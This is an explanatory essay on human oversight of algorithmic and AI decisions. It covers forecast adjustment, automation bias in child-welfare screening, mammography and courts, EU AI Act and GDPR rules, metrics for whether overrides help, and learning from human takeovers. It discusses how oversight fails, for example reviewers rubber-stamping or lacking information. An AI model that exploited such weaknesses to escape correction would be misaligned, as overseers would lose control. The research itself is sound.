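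Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had little chance to add what the model lacked, because they saw the same nine facts it used. Nothing on the screen showed whether a student had done far better than those facts would suggest. The participants were also in Zurich, judging American students, and got no feedback on their accuracy. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that expertise and better information could change the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with no extra information should mostly leave a decent forecast alone, but it doesn't show what people with private information should do.

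### Asking only for the missing part

The manager does have private information, and the office has to decide how to ask for it. It could ask her for a full forecast of next week's applications. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking her only how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that she has and it doesn't use. They call her answer a private information adjustment. In both cases, the algorithm takes her answer as an input.

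If she were perfectly consistent, it wouldn't matter which question the office asked. She would estimate 200 for an ordinary week and 40 more for the closure, so she would answer "240" to one question and "40 more" to the other. The software could convert one answer into the other by adding or subtracting 200.

But people give different answers to the same question on different days. Suppose she sometimes estimates 180 applications for an ordinary week and sometimes 220, and estimates the effect of the closure sometimes at 30 and sometimes at 50. If 240 applications arrive, the four equally likely combinations give these results.

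| Her estimate of an ordinary week | Her estimate of the closure's effect | Her full forecast | Error | Model's 200 plus her adjustment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 30 | 210 | 30 | 230 | 10 |
| 180 | 50 | 230 | 10 | 250 | 10 |
| 220 | 30 | 250 | 10 | 230 | 10 |
| 220 | 50 | 270 | 30 | 250 | 10 |

The full forecasts are off by 20 on average and the adjusted ones by 10. When she makes a full forecast, she redoes work the model has already done better, and mixes her errors in that work with the one thing only she knows.

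The advantage isn't guaranteed. If she always estimated an ordinary week at exactly 200, both methods would be off by 10. If she had hardly any idea what the closure would do, and estimated its effect at either 0 or 80, both would be off by 40 on average.

A simple formula gives the general pattern. Let v be the variance of the private part (here, how much events like closures change the weekly number), p the variance of her random error about the public part, and q the variance of her random error about the private part. If these are independent and the algorithm gives her answer the best possible weight, the expected squared error is larger with the full forecast by

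v²p / ((v + q)(v + p + q))

This is zero when p is zero, grows as p grows, and shrinks as q grows. Ibrahim and colleagues proved the same three relationships in their own models, and their experiments with students and online workers supported them.

The narrower question removes only one kind of error. If the manager always overestimates the effect of a closure, she will overestimate it however the office asks. She also has to know what information the model already uses. If its data include the factory's redundancy notices and it already predicts 240, adding her 40 counts the closure twice and brings the forecast to 280.

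An adjustment of this kind falls between an override and a correction to the data. It needs no field for factory closures, which helps because nobody can build a field for every event. The same question would suit the applicant who missed his reports because he was in hospital. The caseworker could say how much the hospital stay should lower his score, without recording reports that he never filed. But the adjustment affects only one number. If the office also forecasts its payments from local unemployment, that forecast won't account for the closure unless somebody enters it as a fact.

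### The habit of averaging

When nobody asks for the missing part separately, people seem to fall back on a simpler rule. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's,

final prediction = w × own + (1 − w) × algorithm's

and keep w about the same whether or not they know anything extra. They call this naive advice weighting.

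Suppose the manager gives her own forecast a weight of one half. In the week the factory closes, she forecasts 240 and the model forecasts 200, so she submits 220, which is 20 too low. The next week, nothing unusual is going on and the model again forecasts 200. She guesses 180 for no particular reason, so she submits 190 when she should have submitted 200. No fixed weight works for both weeks, because her forecast should get a weight of 1 in the first, when she knows more than the model, and 0 in the second, when she doesn't.

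In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average those predictions with their own, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, participants could see which features the algorithm used, but not its inner workings, and their error fell by 25 percent. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, which cut the error by 34 percent.

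Bohlen and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant benefit from transparency. They showed half of their participants curves of how temperature, time of day and four other factors affected the model's predictions of bicycle rentals. Of the people who saw the curves, 64 percent chose the model, compared with 60 percent of the others. Their average error was also slightly lower, at 109 bicycles compared with 116. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy.

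The two findings are compatible. The people predicting bicycle rentals had the same six factors as the model, so no explanation of the model could have shown them that it lacked something they knew. A list of features helps someone who can compare it with what she knows. For the manager, a one-line note that the model doesn't use news about local employers might be more useful than a detailed account of how it uses the season.

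Such a list could also stop people from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a tumour at 4 to 1 because of a shadow on a scan, and an AI system gives the same odds. If the odds were even to begin with and the two judgments rested on separate evidence, she could multiply them and get 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if both rest on the same shadow, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The caseworker counts a large deposit twice if she finds it suspicious and then treats the high fraud score that comes from it as a second reason for suspicion.

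Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists do neglect this overlap and also give the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes their conclusion that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model mathematically when AI help improves or worsens the decisions of a person who, like the radiologists, has private information and may combine it badly with the AI's recommendation.

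Dividing up the cases requires knowing where people have something to add. One way to find out is to take cases with the same inputs to the algorithm and check whether human judgment still predicts how they turn out. Suppose 100 files all have m = 0.2 and u = 0.8, so each scores 0.56, and the caseworker would clear 40 of them. If investigators check all 100 and find fraud in 2 of those 40 and in 15 of the other 60, she is probably using information that isn't in m or u. If the fraud rate is about the same in both groups, her overrides add only noise.

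### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the most useful field evidence on overrides. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

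For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared the displayed and corrected scores with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

The workers used the model but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the cases with high scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one and around 30 percent of the others. When they investigated, the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15 percent of the others. The workers had evidently noticed a difference in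 risk that the displayed score did not show.

They were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they sent overestimated cases to investigation about as often as correctly scored ones. They sent 66 percent of all cases labelled "mandatory" to investigation and 57 percent of the mislabelled ones, although some of the mislabelled cases may have deserved it for other reasons.

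The workers may have avoided the model's errors without noticing them. They had heard the call, and they could open the records that the model had misread, so they in effect had information that the model lacked. A worker who formed her own view from these sources would often be closer to the correct score than to the displayed one, even if she didn't suspect that anything was wrong with the software.

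De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was a key reason for the good results. They also point out that these workers had learned to screen calls before the model existed, and ask whether people who have the score from the start would do as well.

The overrides protected individual families but did not fix the fault, which kept producing false zeros. The screen showed only a score, not the values behind it. If it had listed them, a worker might have noticed a zero in that field for a family with a long history and reported it. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this possible, but also see a risk that workers would have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. Showing the values could then make errors easier to correct but weaken the independent judgment that made the overrides good.

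### Prisons, courts and businesses

Staff elsewhere depart from their systems much less often. The prison service in Catalonia uses RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, even though only about 18 percent of the people it flags go on to reoffend. Most ratings may be of prisoners it doesn't flag, and agreeing with those may be sensible, so the agreement rate alone doesn't prove automation bias. But the procedure encourages it, because staff see the system's assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it, whereas the hotline workers had a phone call to consider as well as a score.

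Another problem is that judges override recommendations unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies of risk scores in American bail hearings. Some found that the scores did not reduce the number of defendants in jail, and others found a much smaller reduction than many people had expected, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the scores. In Kentucky, the gap between black and white defendants widened. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was black. In Maryland, where human mistakes led to wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to accept those that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh.

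A judge may know something relevant that no score contains, such as how a defendant behaved in court. But an override can also reflect the judge's prejudice, and without a stated reason, a reviewer can't tell the difference. Asking judges to state the missing fact and how much it should matter would at least give the reviewer something to check. None of these studies tested whether that would reduce the disparities, and a biased judge could invent reasons.

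In business forecasting, the evidence is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse, and a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. But *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* mentions case studies in which managers recognised poor statistical forecasts and corrected them. Much of the difference could come from whether people know something the system doesn't. A shop manager who orders extra drinks because the street will host a festival on Saturday is adding information to the forecast, but she probably isn't if she orders extra only because the number looks low to her.

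### From forecasting games to serious decisions

Laboratory experiments have a great advantage over the field studies because they randomly assign who may adjust a forecast, which lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the design. The hotline data can't separate the effects of the workers' training, their access to records and the supervisor's approval. The tendency to average also seems likely to carry over to other settings, since splitting the difference between two numbers requires no special circumstances.

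The experiments' measures of success are harder to apply to the county's decisions. The researchers knew the right answer to every forecast, but the county will never find out what an investigation would have revealed about most of the families it left alone. Predicting risk is also only part of the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a worker has to consider the agency's resources, any recent investigation and what the caller said, so she may be right to depart from even a perfectly accurate score. An experiment that counts every departure from the best forecast as an error would count that decision as a mistake.

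The stakes also differ, and the effect of this is hard to predict. Participants risked only a small bonus, such as the 15 Swiss francs that Sele and Chugunova offered for an accurate estimate. A hotline worker might take more care because a child could come to harm, or she might follow the score because she would have to defend herself if she overrode it and was wrong.

Researchers can more easily test whether results from students and online workers hold for people with professional training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the general public with people at West Point, the US Army's academy, on a task of identifying aircraft. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly identical rates, 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent at West Point, and both did so more often than they accepted wrong advice. This makes it less likely that algorithm aversion is peculiar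 to online samples, though identifying aircraft in an experiment is very different from doing it in combat.

No experiment in this research directly tests the manager's question. Such an experiment would give people facts that the model lacks in some cases and nothing extra in others. Half of the participants could type over the result, and the other half could enter the fact and let the model recalculate. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but they compared two ways of asking people for a number. In the studies with sparrows and emails, people could correct features that the model had detected wrongly, but they could not add information that the model wasn't built to detect.

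## How can one tell whether a person is really in control?

An experiment can compare two designs, but an office that already runs a system has to show that its own caseworker or manager really controls what happens to applicants. European law has two relevant rules, and an office can comply with one while breaking the other.

### Two legal tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, among other things, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also includes the two powers quoted at the outset, one over a result and one over the running system. If the overseer stops the system, it must halt "in a safe state". An agent stopped after placing 300 holds on payments, but before sending any of the letters explaining them, would not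 be in a safe state.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the Act gives little detail on technical design. The developer determines the oversight measures, and the organisation using the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In general, a person does not have to approve each result. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

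The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is concerned with how a particular decision came about. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies whether or not the system uses AI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, a contract makes the processing necessary, or the law authorises it. The organisation must then protect the person's rights, which may include a right to "human intervention". (This is the wide sense of the word. It means that somebody looks at the case and can change the decision.)

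Suppose a trained model at the benefits office decides whose payments to hold.

| How the office works | Does the overseer have the abilities in Article 14? | Is the decision solely automated under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds take effect by themselves. A trained manager can see the reasons, reverse any hold and stop the system. | Yes | Yes, for every hold she doesn't examine |
| A caseworker investigates each case before confirming a hold. Her screen gives no reasons, and nobody can stop the system. | No | No |
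| A caseworker confirms every hold without opening the file. | Possibly | Formally no, in substance yes |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the manager in the first office is a switch. Having the power to step in doesn't make her part of the decision if she doesn't use it, so the office needs one of the three exceptions to Article 22. In the second office, the approval step keeps the decisions outside Article 22 but doesn't give the person approving them the abilities that Article 14 requires.

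Under guidelines from European privacy regulators, a click in the third office is not enough to keep a decision from counting as "solely" automated. Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision must actually consider the case. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

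The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives similar practical advice. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its suggestions. The document expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an office can't cite it as a definition of "solely".

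### Which dates apply

Article 14 has been enacted but doesn't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | 25 May 2018 |
| Article 14 for listed uses, such as certain systems in hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
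| Article 14 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in use before the first two AI Act dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that bought its hiring model in 2025 and doesn't change its design significantly may therefore never have to comply, while a benefits office with an equally old, unchanged model has until August 2030.

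Article 22 could also change, since the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of wider changes to the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

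### What an overseer needs

Neither article specifies in detail what makes a person's involvement real. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) restates in plain terms. An overseer is effective if and only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it, self-control, and fitting intentions. She would lack self-control if she were exhausted or drunk, and having fitting intentions means that she wants to do the job properly.

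Sterz and colleagues argue that this amounts to saying that she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation can't make someone responsible just by naming her as the overseer. A caseworker who can't see the deposits isn't to blame for a hold that only the deposits would have shown to be wrong.

The EDPS lists several mistaken assumptions about oversight that show how each condition can fail. One is that the people involved have the authority to decide. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Staff who have the authority may still hesitate to use it, because they fear the consequences of overriding a result that later proves correct.

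People lack the knowledge they need to control a system when they assume that it will stay within familiar conditions, or hand over to a person when it doesn't. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The system registered no uncertainty, so it didn't warn the driver. The EDPS wants systems to recognise cases they can't handle, such as a benefits file in which the income records contradict the declared income. This would not help with the tax refund, because nothing in that file contradicted the high value of u.

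A work schedule can undermine a person's self-control, as can lack of sleep or sobriety. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong. Faas and colleagues studied what overseers want and didn't measure whether the selective approaches caught more errors.

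Intentions also depend on the organisation. The loan officers who reran the scoring until a loan passed had power, knowledge and self-control, but their pay gave them a reason to misuse all three. Gaube and colleagues point to a more ordinary incentive, productivity targets that reward people for accepting results quickly. Faas and colleagues add that monotonous work can wear down an initially conscientious person, so an office that checked motivation at hiring would need to check it again later.

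### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias doesn't fit neatly under any one of the four conditions. A doctor may have the authority to reject a suggestion, see the case clearly and want to get the diagnosis right, and still give a wrong suggestion too much weight.

Automation bias is also hard to prove from ordinary records. The EDPS describes HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. As with the prison staff in Catalonia, frequent agreement isn't enough to show this bias, and the useful evidence is how people respond when the tool is wrong.

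Researchers can test whether a person is really in control by deliberately giving them wrong suggestions. The EDPS cites an experiment, published as *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

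| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The comparison doesn't show how they would have rated the same images without a suggestion, so bias may not explain the whole drop. Good suggestions may also have raised the figures in the middle column. Still, a gap of 37 to 60 points is too large to dismiss, and these were professionals doing a familiar task.

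The EDPS recommends showing people how confident the AI is and training them in its strengths and weaknesses. Gaube and colleagues are more cautious, citing research in which explanations and transparency did not reliably lead to understanding or good interventions. An office that adopts either recommendation should therefore measure whether it works there.

### Do the corrections outnumber the new mistakes?

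Suppose the model at the benefits office makes 1,000 decisions on whether to hold a payment, and 50 are wrong. An overseer reviews them all. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors, which sounds like a good reason to employ her. But she also reverses 38 of the 950 decisions that were right. The number of errors after her review is

50 − 30 + 38 = 58

so the office would have made fewer mistakes without her.

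To break even, she could wrongly reverse at most 30 of the 950 right decisions, or about 3.2 percent. She reversed 4 percent. In general, if e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the overseer corrects, and r the share of right decisions that she reverses, she reduces the number of errors only if

r < c × e / (1 − e)

With c = 0.6 and e = 0.05, this gives a limit of 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.032, which gets stricter as the system improves.

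| System's error rate | Most right decisions she can reverse, if she corrects 60% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

An overseer who was useful last year can therefore become harmful after a software update, without having changed at all.

An office that counts only overrides would miss this. The overseer made 68 of them, and the same total could mean very different things.

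| Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 18 |
| 34 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 0 | 68 | 118 |

When each decision is a yes or no, a human reviewer improves the results only if more than half of her overrides are right, so a high number of overrides doesn't show that she is helping. A low number is just as ambiguous, because the AI may usually be right or the reviewer may be approving its decisions without checking them. The high acceptance rates behind the worry about approval fatigue are ambiguous in the same way.

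Telling the overseer to override more often wouldn't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough to act. If the overseer acts on weaker evidence, she might correct 40 errors but reverse 90 right decisions, which leaves 100 errors. If she acts only when she has documentary evidence, she might correct 20 errors and reverse 5 right decisions, which leaves 35 errors.

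The same calculation can be done for the radiologists. Someone who copied every suggestion on the 40 mammograms would have made 12 mistakes. At the average rates in the study, an inexperienced radiologist would have made about 15 and a very experienced one between 11 and 12. So even the best group did only about as well as someone who copied every suggestion, because rejecting right suggestions cancelled out nearly all they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

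Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose all 30 errors that the overseer corrected were holds on innocent people's payments, while her 38 mistakes released payments that the office should have checked. If a wrongful hold is four times as bad as a wrongful release, she prevented 120 units of harm and caused 38, so by that measure her oversight was well worth having. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight allows for this weighting because it measures effectiveness by the likelihood and severity of harms. But somebody has to choose the factor of four, and the office and its applicants may disagree about it.

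### How to get the numbers

The calculation requires the right answers, which an office usually doesn't have. The office could thoroughly investigate a random sample of decisions, or mix test files whose answers it already knows in with the real ones. The test files would have to include right decisions as well as wrong ones, because an overseer who reversed everything would get a perfect score if every decision were wrong. The office would also have to make sure no test result affected a real applicant's payments.

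Even then, 1,000 decisions are too few to settle the matter. The overseer was wrong in 38 of her 68 overrides and right in 30, which counts against her. But if she were equally likely to be right or wrong in any override, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 40 percent of the time. The office would need to check roughly 8,000 decisions to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size. A small office may never have that many, but several offices with the same software and procedures could pool their results.

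One can also compare the combined result with what the person would achieve alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: the person must take over when the system fails, the person must detect its errors, or the person and system together must do better than either could alone, a standard the researchers call synergy. If the overseer would have made 120 errors without the model, the combined 58 is far better than her own result but falls short of synergy, because the model alone made 50.

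Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The EDPS also lists the belief that combined systems work better as a mistaken assumption, and warns that a combination can have both the slowness and bias of humans and the inflexibility of machines.

An overseer who raises the number of errors from 50 to 58 is still in control in a plain sense, because she changed 68 results and the office acted on her decisions. The four conditions set a higher standard, since Sterz and colleagues assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Lauber-Rönsberg mentions other purposes, including accountability and human autonomy. Someone who believes that a person should answer for every decision to cut off a family's income might accept eight extra errors in 1,000. That position is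 coherent but needs its own argument, and an office that defends its overseer on grounds of safety can't rely on it.

### A framework from Dagstuhl

Researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met in the summer of 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to work out what effective oversight requires. Their framework, which Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026, has separate layers for the task and its oversight. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who oversee the whole task layer, including its users. These overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and monitor the effects when they do.

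The framework allows for several layers of oversight, much as Baum and Laux suggest. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might notice that the system's accuracy is drifting and retrain it, and a compliance officer might require retraining based on patients' reports. Each goes through the same loop with different information, and the radiologist can pass on a problem she can't solve. She may also use the system in the task layer, which brings back the conflict between her roles as participant and supervisor.

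For testing, the most useful part is a set of preconditions. Three concern monitoring and two concern intervention, and each suggests something to check at the benefits office. (The examples and checks are illustrations and not part of the framework.)

| Precondition | How it might fail | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The screen shows u but not the deposits behind it | See whether the facts needed to spot known errors appear anywhere |
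| The overseer notices it | The refund is on the fourth page of a list | Ask her afterwards what she saw |
| She interprets it correctly | She takes a tax refund for undeclared wages | Ask her to explain some sample cases |
| She is able to act | She needs a signature from a manager who is never there | Have her reverse a test case |
| Acting is feasible in time | Reversing a hold takes two days and rent is due tomorrow | Time it |

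If the overseer misses 20 of 50 errors, the checks help the office find out whether she never had the facts, overlooked them or misread them. More training would not help if the list of deposits was missing.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that organisations can fill in, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the problem to the other. Finding such a risk is useful and takes little more than a meeting. But the researchers tried out the template themselves, and they didn't compare organisations that used it with organisations that didn't. A completed template can show that somebody has thought about oversight, but not that the oversight works.

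### What an inspector can check

An inspector who visits the benefits office after 2030 could easily confirm that a stop button exists, that the caseworker has taken a course and that her job description lets her reverse a hold. It would be much harder to confirm that the caseworker would notice a wrong hold on a busy day.

Awareness of automation bias is especially hard to check. A caseworker can define the term, pass a test on it and still accept wrong results. Article 14 requires the developer to enable her to remain aware of the bias, but it is easier to document that she knows about it than that she resists it.

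The Act also sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch and no maximum for the share of correct decisions she may reverse. It requires oversight commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. Lauber-Rönsberg lists questions this leaves open, such as when oversight is sufficiently effective, how it should work for AI agents, and what applies to a smart toy, which has no organisation behind it to assign an overseer. Delays to the standards that are supposed to make these duties concrete helped postpone the law.

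A single number wouldn't be enough, because an overseer who catches 60 percent of errors can be useful with one system and harmful with another. A more sensible rule might require organisations to report both rates, with the uncertainty, and to explain why they keep an arrangement that adds errors. Langer and colleagues suggest several measures besides detection and overriding, including whether overseers follow the agreed procedure and how outcomes develop over the long term. They also suggest comparing different designs, which would suit the developer better than the small office, because the developer has many customers.

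### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and finds two faults in them. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore promise a safeguard that doesn't work, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid answering for the resulting harm.

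The benefits office shows how this could happen. A critic objects that the model holds too many innocent people's payments, and the office replies that a caseworker reviews every hold. If she spends only 15 seconds on each one, the reply is true, but her reviews don't help the applicants. The reply may still end the discussion, and when a wrongful hold comes to light, the office can blame her for missing it.

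Green would move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification democratically. An agency could cite oversight by its caseworkers as a reason to go ahead only if it could show that they catch errors.

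The first fault is easier to dispute, because the hotline workers in Allegheny County did what Green's evidence suggests people can't do, at least for families whose displayed scores were too low. Their success shows that oversight can work under favourable conditions, such as access to the original records, but it doesn't justify a policy that requires oversight without specifying those conditions.

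Another approach is to accept that overseers are unreliable and design institutions accordingly. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from evidence that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He draws on democratic theory, which has long dealt with officials who shouldn't simply be trusted, and proposes principles for building that distrust into oversight. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat human oversight as one layer of risk management that can't address every risk. Like Green, they worry that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

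These replies defend little of what Green attacks. Nobody in this debate claims that adding a person makes a system safe. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis, and Green's proposal has a gap of its own. A public review before adoption could reject a model that holds too many payments, but reviewers could not know that one applicant's deposit will be a tax refund. Somebody has to be able to handle that case when it comes up, and the review is the right place to ask whether that person will have the time, information and authority.

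### How it looks to the applicant

People whose payments are at stake may judge a human's role differently than an inspector would. Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this through interviews, then an experiment on enforcing rules with the help of algorithms. They varied who made the decision, the type of model and the source of its data. Only who made the decision affected how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the decision-maker was. Perceived ability and integrity in turn influenced how fair people thought the decision was.

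It seems reasonable for applicants to care who decides, since they can't inspect a model but have some idea of what a qualified official should be able to do. They can't tell from the official's title, though, how long she spends on a file. An office could look fairer by having a senior expert confirm the holds, even if the expert clicked through them faster than the caseworker did. Perceived fairness affects whether people accept a decision, but it can't replace the error count.

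Applicants can also supply evidence. The applicant with the tax refund knew from the start what the deposit was, and could have told the office if it had explained the hold. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Motahhare Eslami says that users who investigate and document algorithmic failures themselves often find harms that formal audits miss.

Complaints are a skewed sample, though. People complain about wrongly held payments, but hardly anyone reports receiving a payment that should have been held. People who are ill, or who don't know that a model was involved, may not complain. If the benefits office counted only successful complaints as errors, an overseer who released every payment would appear to have a perfect record.

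## What does a system learn from being corrected or stopped?

When the caseworker removes a flag, relabels a deposit or stops the system, she leaves a record, and developers can train the next version on such records. Herrmann suggests doing so, preferably with an expert approving the changes before they take effect. This approval is sensible because retraining reconfigures the system, so one misleading record can affect applicants whose files the caseworker never opened.

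### Learning to drive from takeovers

The simplest way to teach a program to drive is to record an expert and have the program copy her. But a good driver stays near the middle of her lane, so the recordings hardly ever show how to get back from the edge. The program's small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

An older algorithm, DAgger, lets the half-trained program drive and asks the expert what she would do in the situations it gets into. At each moment, a weighted coin toss decides whose command the car carries out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this spoils the lessons, because a driver who feels the car respond late or not at all starts to steer differently. In their "human-gated" version, the expert decides when to take over:

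1. The expert drives, and the program learns to copy 10,000 of her recorded commands.
2. The program drives while she watches. When she thinks the car is getting into danger, she takes over by turning the wheel.
3. She has full control until the car is safe again, then presses a button to hand it back.
4. The system records her commands only during the takeover.
5. The researchers add these commands to the data and retrain the program. They repeat steps 2 to 5 for five rounds, with about 2,000 new commands in most of them.

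The car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the human-gated program learned faster and more steadily than the DAgger program and the program that only copied recordings. In tests in a real car with simulated obstacles, the program that only copied recordings left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger program left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated program did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that these drives were too few to establish a difference.

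The timing of the takeovers was useful too. The program consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured its "doubt" by how much the networks' commands disagreed. They logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the entries to get a threshold. When they started the simulated car in situations above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as when they started it below, and left the road about 20 times as often. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) similarly uses timing to find the hard parts of a task, since people tend to take over when a robot arm struggles to enter a difficult passage and hand back control once it is through.

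The method needs an expert who can recognise danger quickly. It can also produce bad training examples, because the expert sees the whole road while the program receives only seven numbers, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle in each lane. If she takes over and rightly swerves around a pothole, which none of the seven numbers reflects, the program learns to swerve on a clear road.

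### Robots that learn from imperfect corrections

Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains such a model on its own attempts and on human corrections. The robot tries a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

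A second model then learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The system labels an action positive if it improves the predicted outcome by more than a set amount, and negative otherwise. It labels every action in a human correction positive. The robot's model trains on all the actions and their labels. In use, it receives the positive label so that it produces actions like those labeled positive in training. Unlike HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the expert did, this method also learns from the robot's own successes and failures.

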